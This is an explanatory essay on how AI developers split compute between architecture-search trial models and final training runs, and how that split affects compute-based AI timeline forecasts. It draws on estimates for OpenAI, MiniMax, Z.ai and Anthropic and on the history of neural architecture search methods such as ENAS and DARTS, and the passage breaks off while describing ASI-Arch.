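# How a Fixed Compute Budget Divides Between Architecture Search and Training, and What the Split Does to AI Timeline Estimates

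## Trial models and large training runs as uses of one budget

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use computing power both for experiments to find out how to build a model and for the long, expensive run that trains the model they release. Both draw on the same chips, so a developer with a fixed supply has to divide it between looking for a good design and training the design it already has. The division also matters to forecasters, because several well-known estimates of when advanced AI will arrive are based on how much computation it would take to build and when somebody could afford that amount. The estimated date depends on whether that amount includes the search for a design.

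A compute budget is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Because these numbers are so large, forecasters usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

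Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training a network, developers have to choose its architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one computes. Today's language models use an architecture called the transformer. Training then sets the parameters. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. For example, a network is given a million photos labeled "dog" or "cat", and after each one the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the network more likely to label similar photos correctly.

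Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, a rule that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) adopts from earlier work. A network of 900 billion parameters trained on 18.5 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts compute into money by dividing the FLOP by what a chip actually delivers in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. It assumes a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s that runs at 15 to 35 percent of that peak and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes 80 to 190 million chip-hours and costs $120 million to $560 million. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need 1 to 2.5 months.

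### The budget

The final training run produces the model a developer releases or uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses the same definition when it estimates OpenAI's costs, and excludes the earlier experimental "derisking runs". Those runs produce trial models, which developers train only to learn whether a design is good and usually keep much smaller than the final model. Architecture search means testing alternative designs with trial models, by hand or automatically, and keeping the best.

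Suppose a developer trains N trial models at c FLOP each and then makes a final run of T FLOP. Its budget C is

C = N × c + T

and the search share is the part that goes on trials, N × c / C. With C = 10^26 FLOP, the developer can make one run of that size. It can instead train 10,000 trial models of 10^22 FLOP each, and have nothing left with which to train whatever design they point to. Or it can do half of each, with 5,000 trials and a final run of 5 × 10^25. A trial of 10^22 FLOP is small only by comparison: GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23.

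In practice, trials come in many sizes, and developers also use their chips to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release. Research compute includes all of these uses and the final training runs, but not serving users. Experiment compute is research compute minus the final runs, and architecture search is only one part of it. These distinctions are easy to lose in public discussion. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the $6 million the Chinese company DeepSeek quoted for its V3 model covered training that one model and not the research behind it. Denain and Wu call the final run only the last step in a long process of exploration, and at each of the three developers they examined, it took less than a quarter of the money spent on research compute.

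### What a better design is worth

A developer diverts compute from its final run to trial models in the hope of finding a design that makes better use of the rest. The compute multiplier is the factor by which a design reduces the compute needed for the same performance. In Amodei's example, a multiplier of 2 cuts the training cost of reaching a given score on a coding test from $10 million to $5 million. He writes that every leading company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and once in a while of about 10.

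Effective compute is physical training compute times the multiplier. If the developer who spent half the budget on trials finds a design twice as efficient as the old one, the remaining run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to 10^26 FLOP with the old design, which is what the developer would have had without searching. A search that takes half the budget therefore has to improve efficiency by more than a factor of 2 to increase effective compute within that budget. In general, a search that takes a share s of the budget breaks even at a multiplier of 1/(1 − s).

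| Trial models of 10^22 FLOP | Final run (FLOP) | Search share | Multiplier needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10^25 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 5 × 10^25 | 50% | 2 |
| 9,000 | 10^25 | 90% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% | no multiplier is enough |

By these figures, one of Amodei's small multipliers justifies using up to a sixth of the budget on search, and one of his very large ones justifies using up to nine tenths. This arithmetic undervalues search a little, because a developer can use a discovery in every later run without repeating the search, and several small multipliers can compound. Rivals can use the discovery too. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost.

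A multiplier is a ratio, so it needs a stated baseline. An early definition, from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), is how many times fewer operations it takes to train the models of 2018 than it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they could do the same things. Ho and colleagues use a reference year as the baseline. They treat effective compute as physical compute multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the time since that year. They fitted this formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

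The measured gain also depends on the scale of the comparison. Their central estimate, 8.4 months, compounds to about 20,000-fold over ten years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a gain of only about eightfold when it compares a very small transformer, trained with 10^15 FLOP, to an LSTM, an older architecture that transformers replaced. At 2023 compute levels, it attributes 72 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which is not a change of architecture. A claim that some design is "twice as efficient" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the baseline and the size of the models.

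### From compute to a date

A compute-based timeline starts from an estimate of how much training compute some level of AI would require. The best-known example is the report that Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted in 2020. Her target was "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody has trained such a system, so the forecaster needs a compute anchor, a reference quantity of computation from which to guess the requirement. Cotra took hers from biology, for instance from the processing that a human brain does while it grows up. Next the forecaster projects how much compute a project will be able to afford each year, given trends in spending, in chip prices and in the efficiency of algorithms. The forecast date is where the two lines cross. If the requirement is R, today's affordable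 amount is A and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

log(R/A) / log(g)

Suppose that R is 10^30 FLOP and A is 10^26. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, reports that Cotra's assumptions amounted to growth of about 3.6 times a year, which gives a wait of a little over seven years. It puts the actual rate at 10.7 times a year, combining a factor of 3.6 from more physical compute with a factor of 3.0 from better algorithms. At that rate the wait is under four years. According to the essay, underestimating algorithmic progress caused most of the error in Cotra's median date, which fell in the 2050s and which its author no longer finds plausible. If so, the size of the anchors accounted for much less of the error.

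The requirement R might cover only the final training run, on the assumption that developers will by then know which design to train, or it might also cover the search for that design. If a developer uses nine tenths of its compute budget on trials, including the search makes R ten times larger. That delays the crossing by just under a year at the faster growth rate and by nearly two years at the slower one.

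A projected trend in the size of single training runs must be compared with the compute required for a single run, and a trend in total research compute with a requirement that includes the experiments. A projection can also include the gains from search without counting the compute that search used. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, for example, methods improve with calendar time, and no term counts the trial models trained to find those improvements.

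### Two things that "training" can mean

Much confusion on this point comes from the word "training". In machine learning, it means setting the parameters of one network whose architecture is already fixed. When a forecaster asks how much computation it took to "train" the human brain, the answer could refer to one person's learning from birth to adulthood or to the evolution of the brain that does the learning. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of Cotra's report likens that evolution to a very large search over possible neural architectures and environments. The summary's median figures for the two readings differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, a gap that would take more than twelve years to close even with growth by a factor of 10.7 a year.

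In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra explained the assumption behind each reading. Counting a single lifetime means assuming that programmers could somehow write down the algorithm by which a baby develops. Counting evolution means assuming that they would have to repeat the search that produced that algorithm, on top of the baby's own learning. She also said that older forecasts from the 1990s had asked only when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap, and had left out what it would take to find the program to run on it. The word "search" is also ambiguous, because ordinary training is already a search through possible parameter settings. Architecture search is a second search wrapped around the first, and each step of it can require training a whole model.

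A lifetime count may leave out a lot. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, and that animals learn fast because they are born with highly structured connections in their brains. If he is right, the computation in one childhood covers only the learning of a creature that has already inherited the results of an enormous evolutionary search.

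AI developers may not need to run a search of that size. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to code that programmers write and a lifetime of learning to the training of a model, so the programmers take the place of evolution. He argues that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to design by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, he says, take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so people are better placed to design them. In his account, automated architecture search adjusts a handful of settings within a design that a human wrote.

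This is a good argument against counting all of evolution's compute in the estimate of what developers need, but a weaker one for leaving out search compute entirely. The engineering that Byrnes describes includes trial and error and repeated testing, and testing a learning algorithm generally requires training something with it. Karnofsky likewise lists running experiments among the things a project needs besides the compute for the training itself. Human insight can reduce the number of designs worth trying, but each design that engineers try adds c to the total compute used.

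## Measuring how AI developers divide their compute

AI developers do not publish what they spend on trial models. Outsiders can sometimes find a company's total spending on research compute in press reports or investor documents, and can estimate the cost of its final training runs from the models it has released. Subtracting the training cost from the total gives an estimate of what the company spent on compute for experiments, an unknown share of which went to architecture search.

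Early estimates of this split involved a lot of guessing. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated that the final training run of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cost about $3 million and the whole project cost $3 million to $10 million, which would mean the final run took 30 to 100 percent of the compute spending. He got the $3 million figure by pricing the run at public cloud rates and dividing by ten, because he thought using its own chips cost DeepMind about a tenth as much.

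### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on reports in The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing a cost spreads it over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion was one year's portion of a larger bill. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which makes the full bill $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI counted both as research compute, for a total of $5 billion. A four-year schedule would make the total $7 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year were projections.

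To estimate the amount to subtract, Epoch AI counted models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. This period is a quarter later than the one used for spending because companies train models some months before releasing them. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive to train. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware that trained it than about its FLOP, so it based the cost estimate on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of each range give about $390 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion.

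Epoch AI estimated FLOP for the other models and converted the estimates to dollars. For example, its estimate for GPT-4o was between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It assumed that each of OpenAI's reasoning models added 1 to 30 percent to the compute of the model it started from. The final runs came to 9.6 percent of research compute, or about $480 million.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the final-run share, so the percentage depends on whether the window includes that model. OpenAI released it in February 2025, about five months after its training probably ended. If Epoch AI had closed the window at the end of 2024, the share would have dropped to about 2 percent. The broader finding is more robust, because even with the highest value for every input, GPT-4.5 would have cost just under a quarter of the $5 billion.

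### MiniMax and Z.ai

A single company in a single year is thin evidence. In January 2026 two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents disclosed what they had spent on research compute. Denain and Wu repeated the OpenAI exercise on them, again matching each spending period to the models released one quarter later. To price a final run they used the conversion from FLOP to dollars described in the previous section, which as a formula is

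cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run actually achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

| Company | Research compute | Spending period | Models counted | Final-run share | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | Apr 2024 – Mar 2025 | 9.6% | $480 million |
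| MiniMax | $141 million | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | Jan – Dec 2025 | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | 12.3% | $27 million |

Neither utilization nor price is known exactly, so Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. In each run they applied the same utilization and price to every model, reasoning that both reflect market conditions at the time. Errors therefore do not cancel out between models, so the resulting ranges are wider. When a developer had published too little to determine a model's FLOP, Denain and Wu drew that number from a range as well.

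The cost of reinforcement learning is especially hard to estimate. The model generates many answers and learns from their scores, and generating text uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu put chip utilization at 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. A given run costs about three times as much at the geometric midpoint of the lower range as at that of the higher one.

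The MiniMax result has a bigger weakness, which is that the training cost of its video generator, Hailuo 02, is very uncertain. Denain and Wu's 90 percent interval runs from $5 million to $51 million, or 4 to 36 percent of MiniMax's total spending on research compute. They find their median of $18 million reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most commercially. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's final-run share drops from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The 12.2 percent figure is too low, because it removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves its experiments in the total.

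The Z.ai figure probably errs in the opposite direction, overstating the final run's share at 12.3 percent. The company's disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but omits any research it did on its own hardware. Including that research would raise the total and lower the final run's share.

### Dollars are not FLOP

These percentages are shares of spending, whereas the previous section measured the budget in FLOP. The two measures give different splits because, according to Denain and Wu, a dollar generally buys less computation in an experiment than in a final run. Engineers tune a final run to keep the chips busy for weeks. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, and the developer pays for the chips throughout.

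How much this matters is easy to work out, though nobody has published the size of the gap. Let f be the final-run share of spending and k the computation that a dollar buys in an experiment, relative to a dollar in a final run. The final-run share of FLOP is then

f / (f + k(1 − f))

If experiments get half as much computation per dollar as final runs, final runs' share of FLOP rises from 9.6 to about 18 percent for OpenAI, from 12.3 to 22 percent for Z.ai and from 22.6 to 37 percent for MiniMax. For final runs to make up half of the FLOP, experiments would have to get only about 11 percent as much computation per dollar at OpenAI and about 29 percent at MiniMax, which is more plausible. So the claim that final runs are a minority of the computation, as well as of the money, is fairly safe for OpenAI and less so for MiniMax.

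### The most that architecture search could have used

Only part of the remaining 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to finding out what to train. Some went to synthetic data and unreleased models, which are in the remainder only because the method limits final runs to released models. Many real experiments also have nothing to do with architecture. For example, a developer might train the same network on two mixtures of text, or test a new way of scoring answers in reinforcement learning.

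Denain and Wu also left out models that companies served directly to customers without releasing them publicly. They think this makes little difference, since the companies probably released their largest models or built the private ones with a little extra training on top of the public ones. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is also debatable whether the large model's training counts as part of the smaller model's final run.

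The subtraction therefore gives an upper limit for architecture search. The last column of the table below assumes that a dollar buys half as much computation in experiments as in final runs.

| Company | Spending outside final runs | Most that search could be, by spending | Most that search could be, by FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $4.5 billion | 90.4% | 82% |
| MiniMax | $109 million | 77.4% | 63% |
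| Z.ai | $189 million | 87.7% | 78% |

These ceilings depend on the central estimates. Leaving out Hailuo, for example, raises MiniMax's ceiling to 87.8 percent of spending, and a four-year amortization schedule raises OpenAI's to 93 percent. There is no comparable floor, because the disclosed totals would look the same if all three companies had spent almost nothing on architecture search.

A plausible search share can be far below the ceiling. If a tenth of OpenAI's experiment spending went on architecture search, that would be about $450 million, or 9 percent of its spending on research compute, and nearly as much as it spent on all of its final runs. A search share of 9 percent breaks even with a compute multiplier of 1.1, while a share of 90 percent needs a multiplier of 10. A forecaster who treats all experiment compute as architecture search could therefore greatly overestimate the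 multiplier a better design needs to break even. The totals also describe only how developers used their chips, which may not be the best use of them.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should spend a larger part of their research compute on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders' work. A company at the frontier has to find out for itself which ideas work at scale, while followers can read publications, hear rumors, study the leading models or train on their output. Sometimes followers can decide where to concentrate just from knowing that something is possible.

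MiniMax fits this pattern, because its final runs cost about 1/15 as much as OpenAI's but its other research compute cost about 1/41 as much, so it cut back much more on experiments than on training. It may also have had an unusual amount of help, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train on. Z.ai hardly fits, because its final runs cost about 1/18 as much as OpenAI's and its other research compute about 1/24 as much, a difference well within the error ranges.

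The case for MiniMax is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on the Hailuo video models. Without them, MiniMax's figure is 12.2 percent, practically the same as Z.ai's 12.3. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies, and I think the ratio is also a crude test of the idea. A follower that trains on a leading model's output may need only a smaller final run as well as fewer experiments. If both shrink by the same factor, the ratio stays the same even though copying has saved the follower a great deal of compute.

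### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

The split can also change quickly within one company. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its research compute grew. GPT-5 was likely the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor.

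In pre-training, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by having it practice solving problems step by step. Until about 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training compute adds only about 2 percent to the total. Once researchers found techniques that made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, developers could improve a model with far less additional compute by expanding post-training.

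Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough and varies with the test used to measure performance. The $200 million is a round number, about half the midpoint of Epoch AI's own cluster figures for GPT-4.5.

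According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time and the experiment compute to put the savings into post-training a much larger model. Scaling up post-training requires many tests, each of which uses more compute on a larger model, and suitable training data takes time to collect. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had reason to release something soon. It scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5 in August 2025.

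OpenAI's spending on research compute, by contrast, was expected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, a projection reported in the press. Epoch AI concludes from the direction of this change that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Judging OpenAI's research effort by its largest final run would therefore have wrongly suggested a decline. If Epoch AI is right about the cause, much of the extra experimentation went into post-training methods, so a rise in experiment compute is poor evidence of a rise in architecture search.

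Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It cites one estimate that developers were increasing the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would close a hundredfold gap with pre-training in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would require a much larger run.

### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025

Most newer figures cover the split between research and serving users instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two. Research took about 74 percent in 2024, based on spending of $5 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference. Press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's total cloud spending in 2025 at $16 billion. Half of that is $8 billion, close to the earlier projection of $9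 billion for research. By these figures, OpenAI's total compute spending in 2025 was about 2.4 times its 2024 level, while its research spending was only 1.6 to 1.8 times its 2024 level. A forecaster who assumed that research compute grew as fast as the total would have overestimated its growth.

Anthropic's draft prospectus can be used to check the press reports behind many of these estimates. Epoch AI used reporting in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion in total. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* cites the draft prospectus for a figure of $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that year. The categories may not match exactly, but the gap of about 7 percent suggests that leaked totals can be reasonably accurate.

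Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and up to $640 million for free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and internal use. By the same calculation, the share was a little over 50 percent in the first half of 2025. At OpenAI, by contrast, research's share of compute shrank between 2024 and 2025.

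The remainder is harder to interpret than OpenAI's was in 2024 because "internal use" includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, which is neither a training run nor a trial of a new design.

Higher prices make the more recent spending figures harder to interpret. According to a November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The investor-data site Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half, and that $5 billion of it was for short-term compute at higher prices. Because of those prices, the computation Anthropic received that quarter must have grown more slowly than its spending.

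Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. To separate Anthropic's final training runs from its experiments, an outsider would have to estimate and price the FLOP used to train each Claude model, as Denain and Wu did for MiniMax and Z.ai.

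## How automated architecture search spends its compute

Unlike the big AI companies, researchers who publish an automated architecture search usually report how many trial models they trained. Their papers show how many trials (N) searches have run in practice, how much compute each trial used (c), and how much the trials helped.

In an automated search, researchers first define a search space, the set of designs the program can choose from. The program picks a design, trains a trial model briefly, scores it on data held back from training, and uses the score to pick the next design. It repeats this until the search budget runs out. The researchers then usually retrain a few of the best designs for longer and give the winner a full training run.

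A convenient measure of cost is the search-to-training ratio,

r = N × c / T

where T is again the compute of the final run. The search share is then r / (1 + r), and the break-even multiplier is simply 1 + r. A search that costs a thousand times as much as the final run would need a design about a thousand times as efficient, so it makes sense only if developers reuse the design in many runs or in a far larger one.

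### Training every candidate from scratch

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) searched for networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their networks had layers of filters, small grids of weights that slide over an image. For each layer, the search chose among four filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, or 64 combinations. A 15-layer network therefore had about 10^27 possible versions, before counting shortcuts between layers.

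A small separate network, the controller, wrote each design one choice at a time. The program trained the resulting trial model for 50 epochs, or passes through the 45,000 training images, and measured its accuracy on another 5,000. It then adjusted the controller by reinforcement learning, with a step proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log P(design)

Here R is the reward, based on the trial model's accuracy, and b is a running average of the rewards for earlier designs. The last term is the change in the controller's parameters that makes it more likely to write the same design again. The update therefore makes designs that beat the average more likely and those that fall short less likely.

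Zoph and Le trained 12,800 trial models this way, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that this took two weeks, but another survey, *AutoML* (2019), reports 28 days. The total would be 11,200 or 22,400 GPU-days, which is 21 or 42 GPU-hours per trial. The final model was larger than the trial models and trained for longer. If training it took ten times as much compute as a trial, the search-to-training ratio was 1,280.

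With that compute, Zoph and Le found a network that misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images, against 3.74 percent for the best human design of a similar type. Another human design had already reached 3.46 percent. A parallel search on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, trained about 15,000 designs for a recurrent cell, the unit that an LSTM repeats for every word. The best one reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is still choosing among, so lower is better. Zoph and Le also put the cell into Google's much larger translation system without retuning it. Translations improved by 0.5 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, at the same computational complexity. This tested the gain at a larger scale, but nobody independent of them had done so.

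Real and colleagues replaced the controller with evolution. An evolutionary search keeps a population of trained designs, copies a good one with a random change, trains the copy, and replaces another member with it. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, list this search at 3,150 GPU-days and an error of 2.55 percent on CIFAR-10. A second reinforcement-learning search from Google, NASNet, took 2,000 GPU-days and reached 2.65 percent. At the four GPU-hours that Li and Talwalkar give for one fully trained candidate, 3,150 GPU-days would cover about 19,000 trials. They spent 6 GPU-days on the long training runs of four finalists, or 1.5 each. Dividing 3,150 by 1.5 gives Real and colleagues' search a search-to-training ratio of about 2,100, though this is a rough estimate because the chips differed.

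In 2019, the Evolved Transformer search applied the same approach to language to find a better translation model. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost at up to $150,000 on 200 of Google's own AI chips, because the search trained many candidates from scratch. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that the resulting model scored 29.8 BLEU from English to German, 0.6 points more than the 29.2 scored by the paper's own copy of a standard transformer.

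A search can also produce very simple changes. *Primer* (2021) attributes most of the gain from a later transformer search to two of them. One squares the output of the ReLU, a function in the transformer that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The other adds a small filter to the attention mechanism that mixes each token's values with those of its neighbors. Either change takes a few lines of code, so other developers can easily copy it, and each training run that uses it lowers the industry-wide ratio of search compute to training compute.

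### Stopping weak candidates early

The obvious way to save compute is to stop training candidates that look bad. Successive halving does this in rounds. It trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst, and trains the rest for longer. Li and Talwalkar kept the best quarter in each round, rather than the half that the name suggests, and trained those candidates four times as long. Their rule gives the following rounds when it starts with 256 candidates trained for one epoch each.

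| Round | Candidates | Epochs each has had by the end | Epochs added in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 192 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 192 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 192 |
| 5 | 1 | 256 | 192 |

In the second round, for example, 64 survivors each get three more epochs, for a total of 192 epochs. The whole search takes 1,024 epochs, as many as training four candidates in full. Training all 256 candidates in full, for 256 epochs each, would take 65,536 epochs, 64 times as many as the search.

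Successive halving assumes that the networks leading early in training will also lead at the end, which is often false. Li and Talwalkar trained four finalists from one search method for 100 epochs, then continued training them to 600. The network that led at 100 epochs finished last, and the one in third place finished first. Successive halving would have dropped the eventual winner if it had kept only the top quarter at 100 epochs.

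Hyperband reduces the risk of dropping slow starters too early by running successive halving several times with different numbers of candidates. Using about 1,024 epochs each, one version can start 256 candidates at one epoch each, another can start about 25 at 16 epochs each, and a third can train four in full. Slow starters survive longer in the later versions, but those versions try fewer designs.

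### Sharing parameters between candidates

Even with early stopping, the search trains every candidate from random parameters and then discards the trained parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) identifies this waste as the reason for parameter sharing, also called weight sharing. This method builds one large network in which each candidate is a path, and candidates that use the same connection share its parameters.

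*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced this method under the name ENAS. Instead of N × c, the search costs

S + N × e

where S is the cost of training the shared network once and e is the cost of scoring one candidate with the parameters it inherits. Scoring takes no training, so e is tiny. On CIFAR-10, Li and Talwalkar estimate about four GPU-hours per candidate for full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and 0.8 minutes with weight sharing. ENAS needed one ordinary GPU for less than 16 hours, where NASNet had needed at least 32,400 GPU-hours. That is a reduction of more than 1,000 times within about two years of Zoph and Le's paper.

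Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, went a step further and removed the separate trials altogether. At each point where the designer has to choose among operations, DARTS runs all of them and adds up their outputs:

output = p₁ × o₁(x) + p₂ × o₂(x) + … 

The weights p add up to one, and ordinary training adjusts them together with the network's parameters. At the end, the program keeps only the operation with the largest weight at each point. Four search attempts took about 4 GPU-days in total. The selected network misclassified 2.76 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images, not much worse than the 2.65 percent for NASNet, whose search took 2,000 GPU-days.

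These methods no longer give each candidate a trustworthy score. The shared parameters are a compromise between thousands of designs, so a candidate's score depends partly on how well other designs' training happens to suit it. DARTS also mixes many operations at once, which uses so much memory that it has to search with a smaller network than the one it finally trains. *DARTS+* (2019) reports a bad case on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, where DARTS chose a network full of connections that merely copy their input, plausibly because copying needs no training and so looks good early on. *DARTS+* stops the search sooner to avoid this.

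Repeat runs also gave different results. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the perplexity of 56.3 reported for the published ENAS design on Penn Treebank, and a rerun reported in the DARTS paper got a worse result of 58.6. Users therefore have to repeat the search several times and fully train several of the winning designs, which Li and Talwalkar expect to make such methods use much more compute than advertised. The original ENAS search used about a third as much compute as one full training run. A later, more careful search, including training the finalists, took 6 GPU-days, or about as much as four full training runs.

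### Random search as a baseline

All of these methods use scores to guide the choice of the next design, so the natural test is to compare them with random search using the same compute. Zoph and Le did this and found that their controller did better. Later papers tested random search less thoroughly. The ENAS comparison used a single random design, and the DARTS comparison used 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10.

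Li and Talwalkar tested random search on a fair compute budget. They drew designs at random from the DARTS search space and stopped training the weak ones early, as in the table above. This let them try more than 300 designs in 2 GPU-days on Penn Treebank, the same amount of compute as DARTS, and more than 700 in 9 GPU-days on CIFAR-10. In a second experiment, they combined random search with weight sharing.

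| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 average error | Search cost on CIFAR-10, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, few designs | 59.4 | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% | 10 |

Random search with weight sharing beat DARTS on text (Penn Treebank) and came close on images. The difference on text is within the noise, since a second random search with different starting values reached a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5. On images, the error rates of six searches ranged from 2.85 to 3.00 percent. On text, a human-designed model beat every cell found by search, with a perplexity of 54.4.

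This suggests that the enormous early budgets went mostly to measuring many candidates, and that little of the benefit came from choosing them cleverly. Much of the performance came from the people who designed the search space. They had already decided which operations to allow and how to stack the parts, so the best of 24 random designs was only half a percentage point worse than the DARTS winner. Real and colleagues' search used about 325 times the compute of random search with weight sharing and lowered the error by 0.3 points, though the comparison is loose because the search spaces differed.

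Two small benchmarks cannot show that intelligent search is useless in general. Li and Talwalkar propose a better measure of a search method, which is how much more compute random search would need to match it. This is the counterpart of the compute multiplier for an architecture. For forecasters, the history is mainly a warning against extrapolating from one search. A forecaster in 2016 who assumed that finding an architecture would keep taking as much compute as Zoph and Le's 12,800 trials would have overestimated the 2018 requirement by three orders of magnitude, because evaluating candidates had come to take less compute.

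### Language models as designers

The searches above choose from options that people wrote. A language model can instead write the code for a new architecture, so the search space becomes almost any program. It can also read papers and earlier results before proposing an architecture. Most of this work concerns linear attention. A standard transformer compares each token with all earlier ones, so the compute this takes grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention compresses the earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, so long texts take much less compute.

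Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe a system called ASI-Arch. Its language models propose a change, write the code, debug it, and analyze the result for the next attempt. They started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers. The funnel had four stages:

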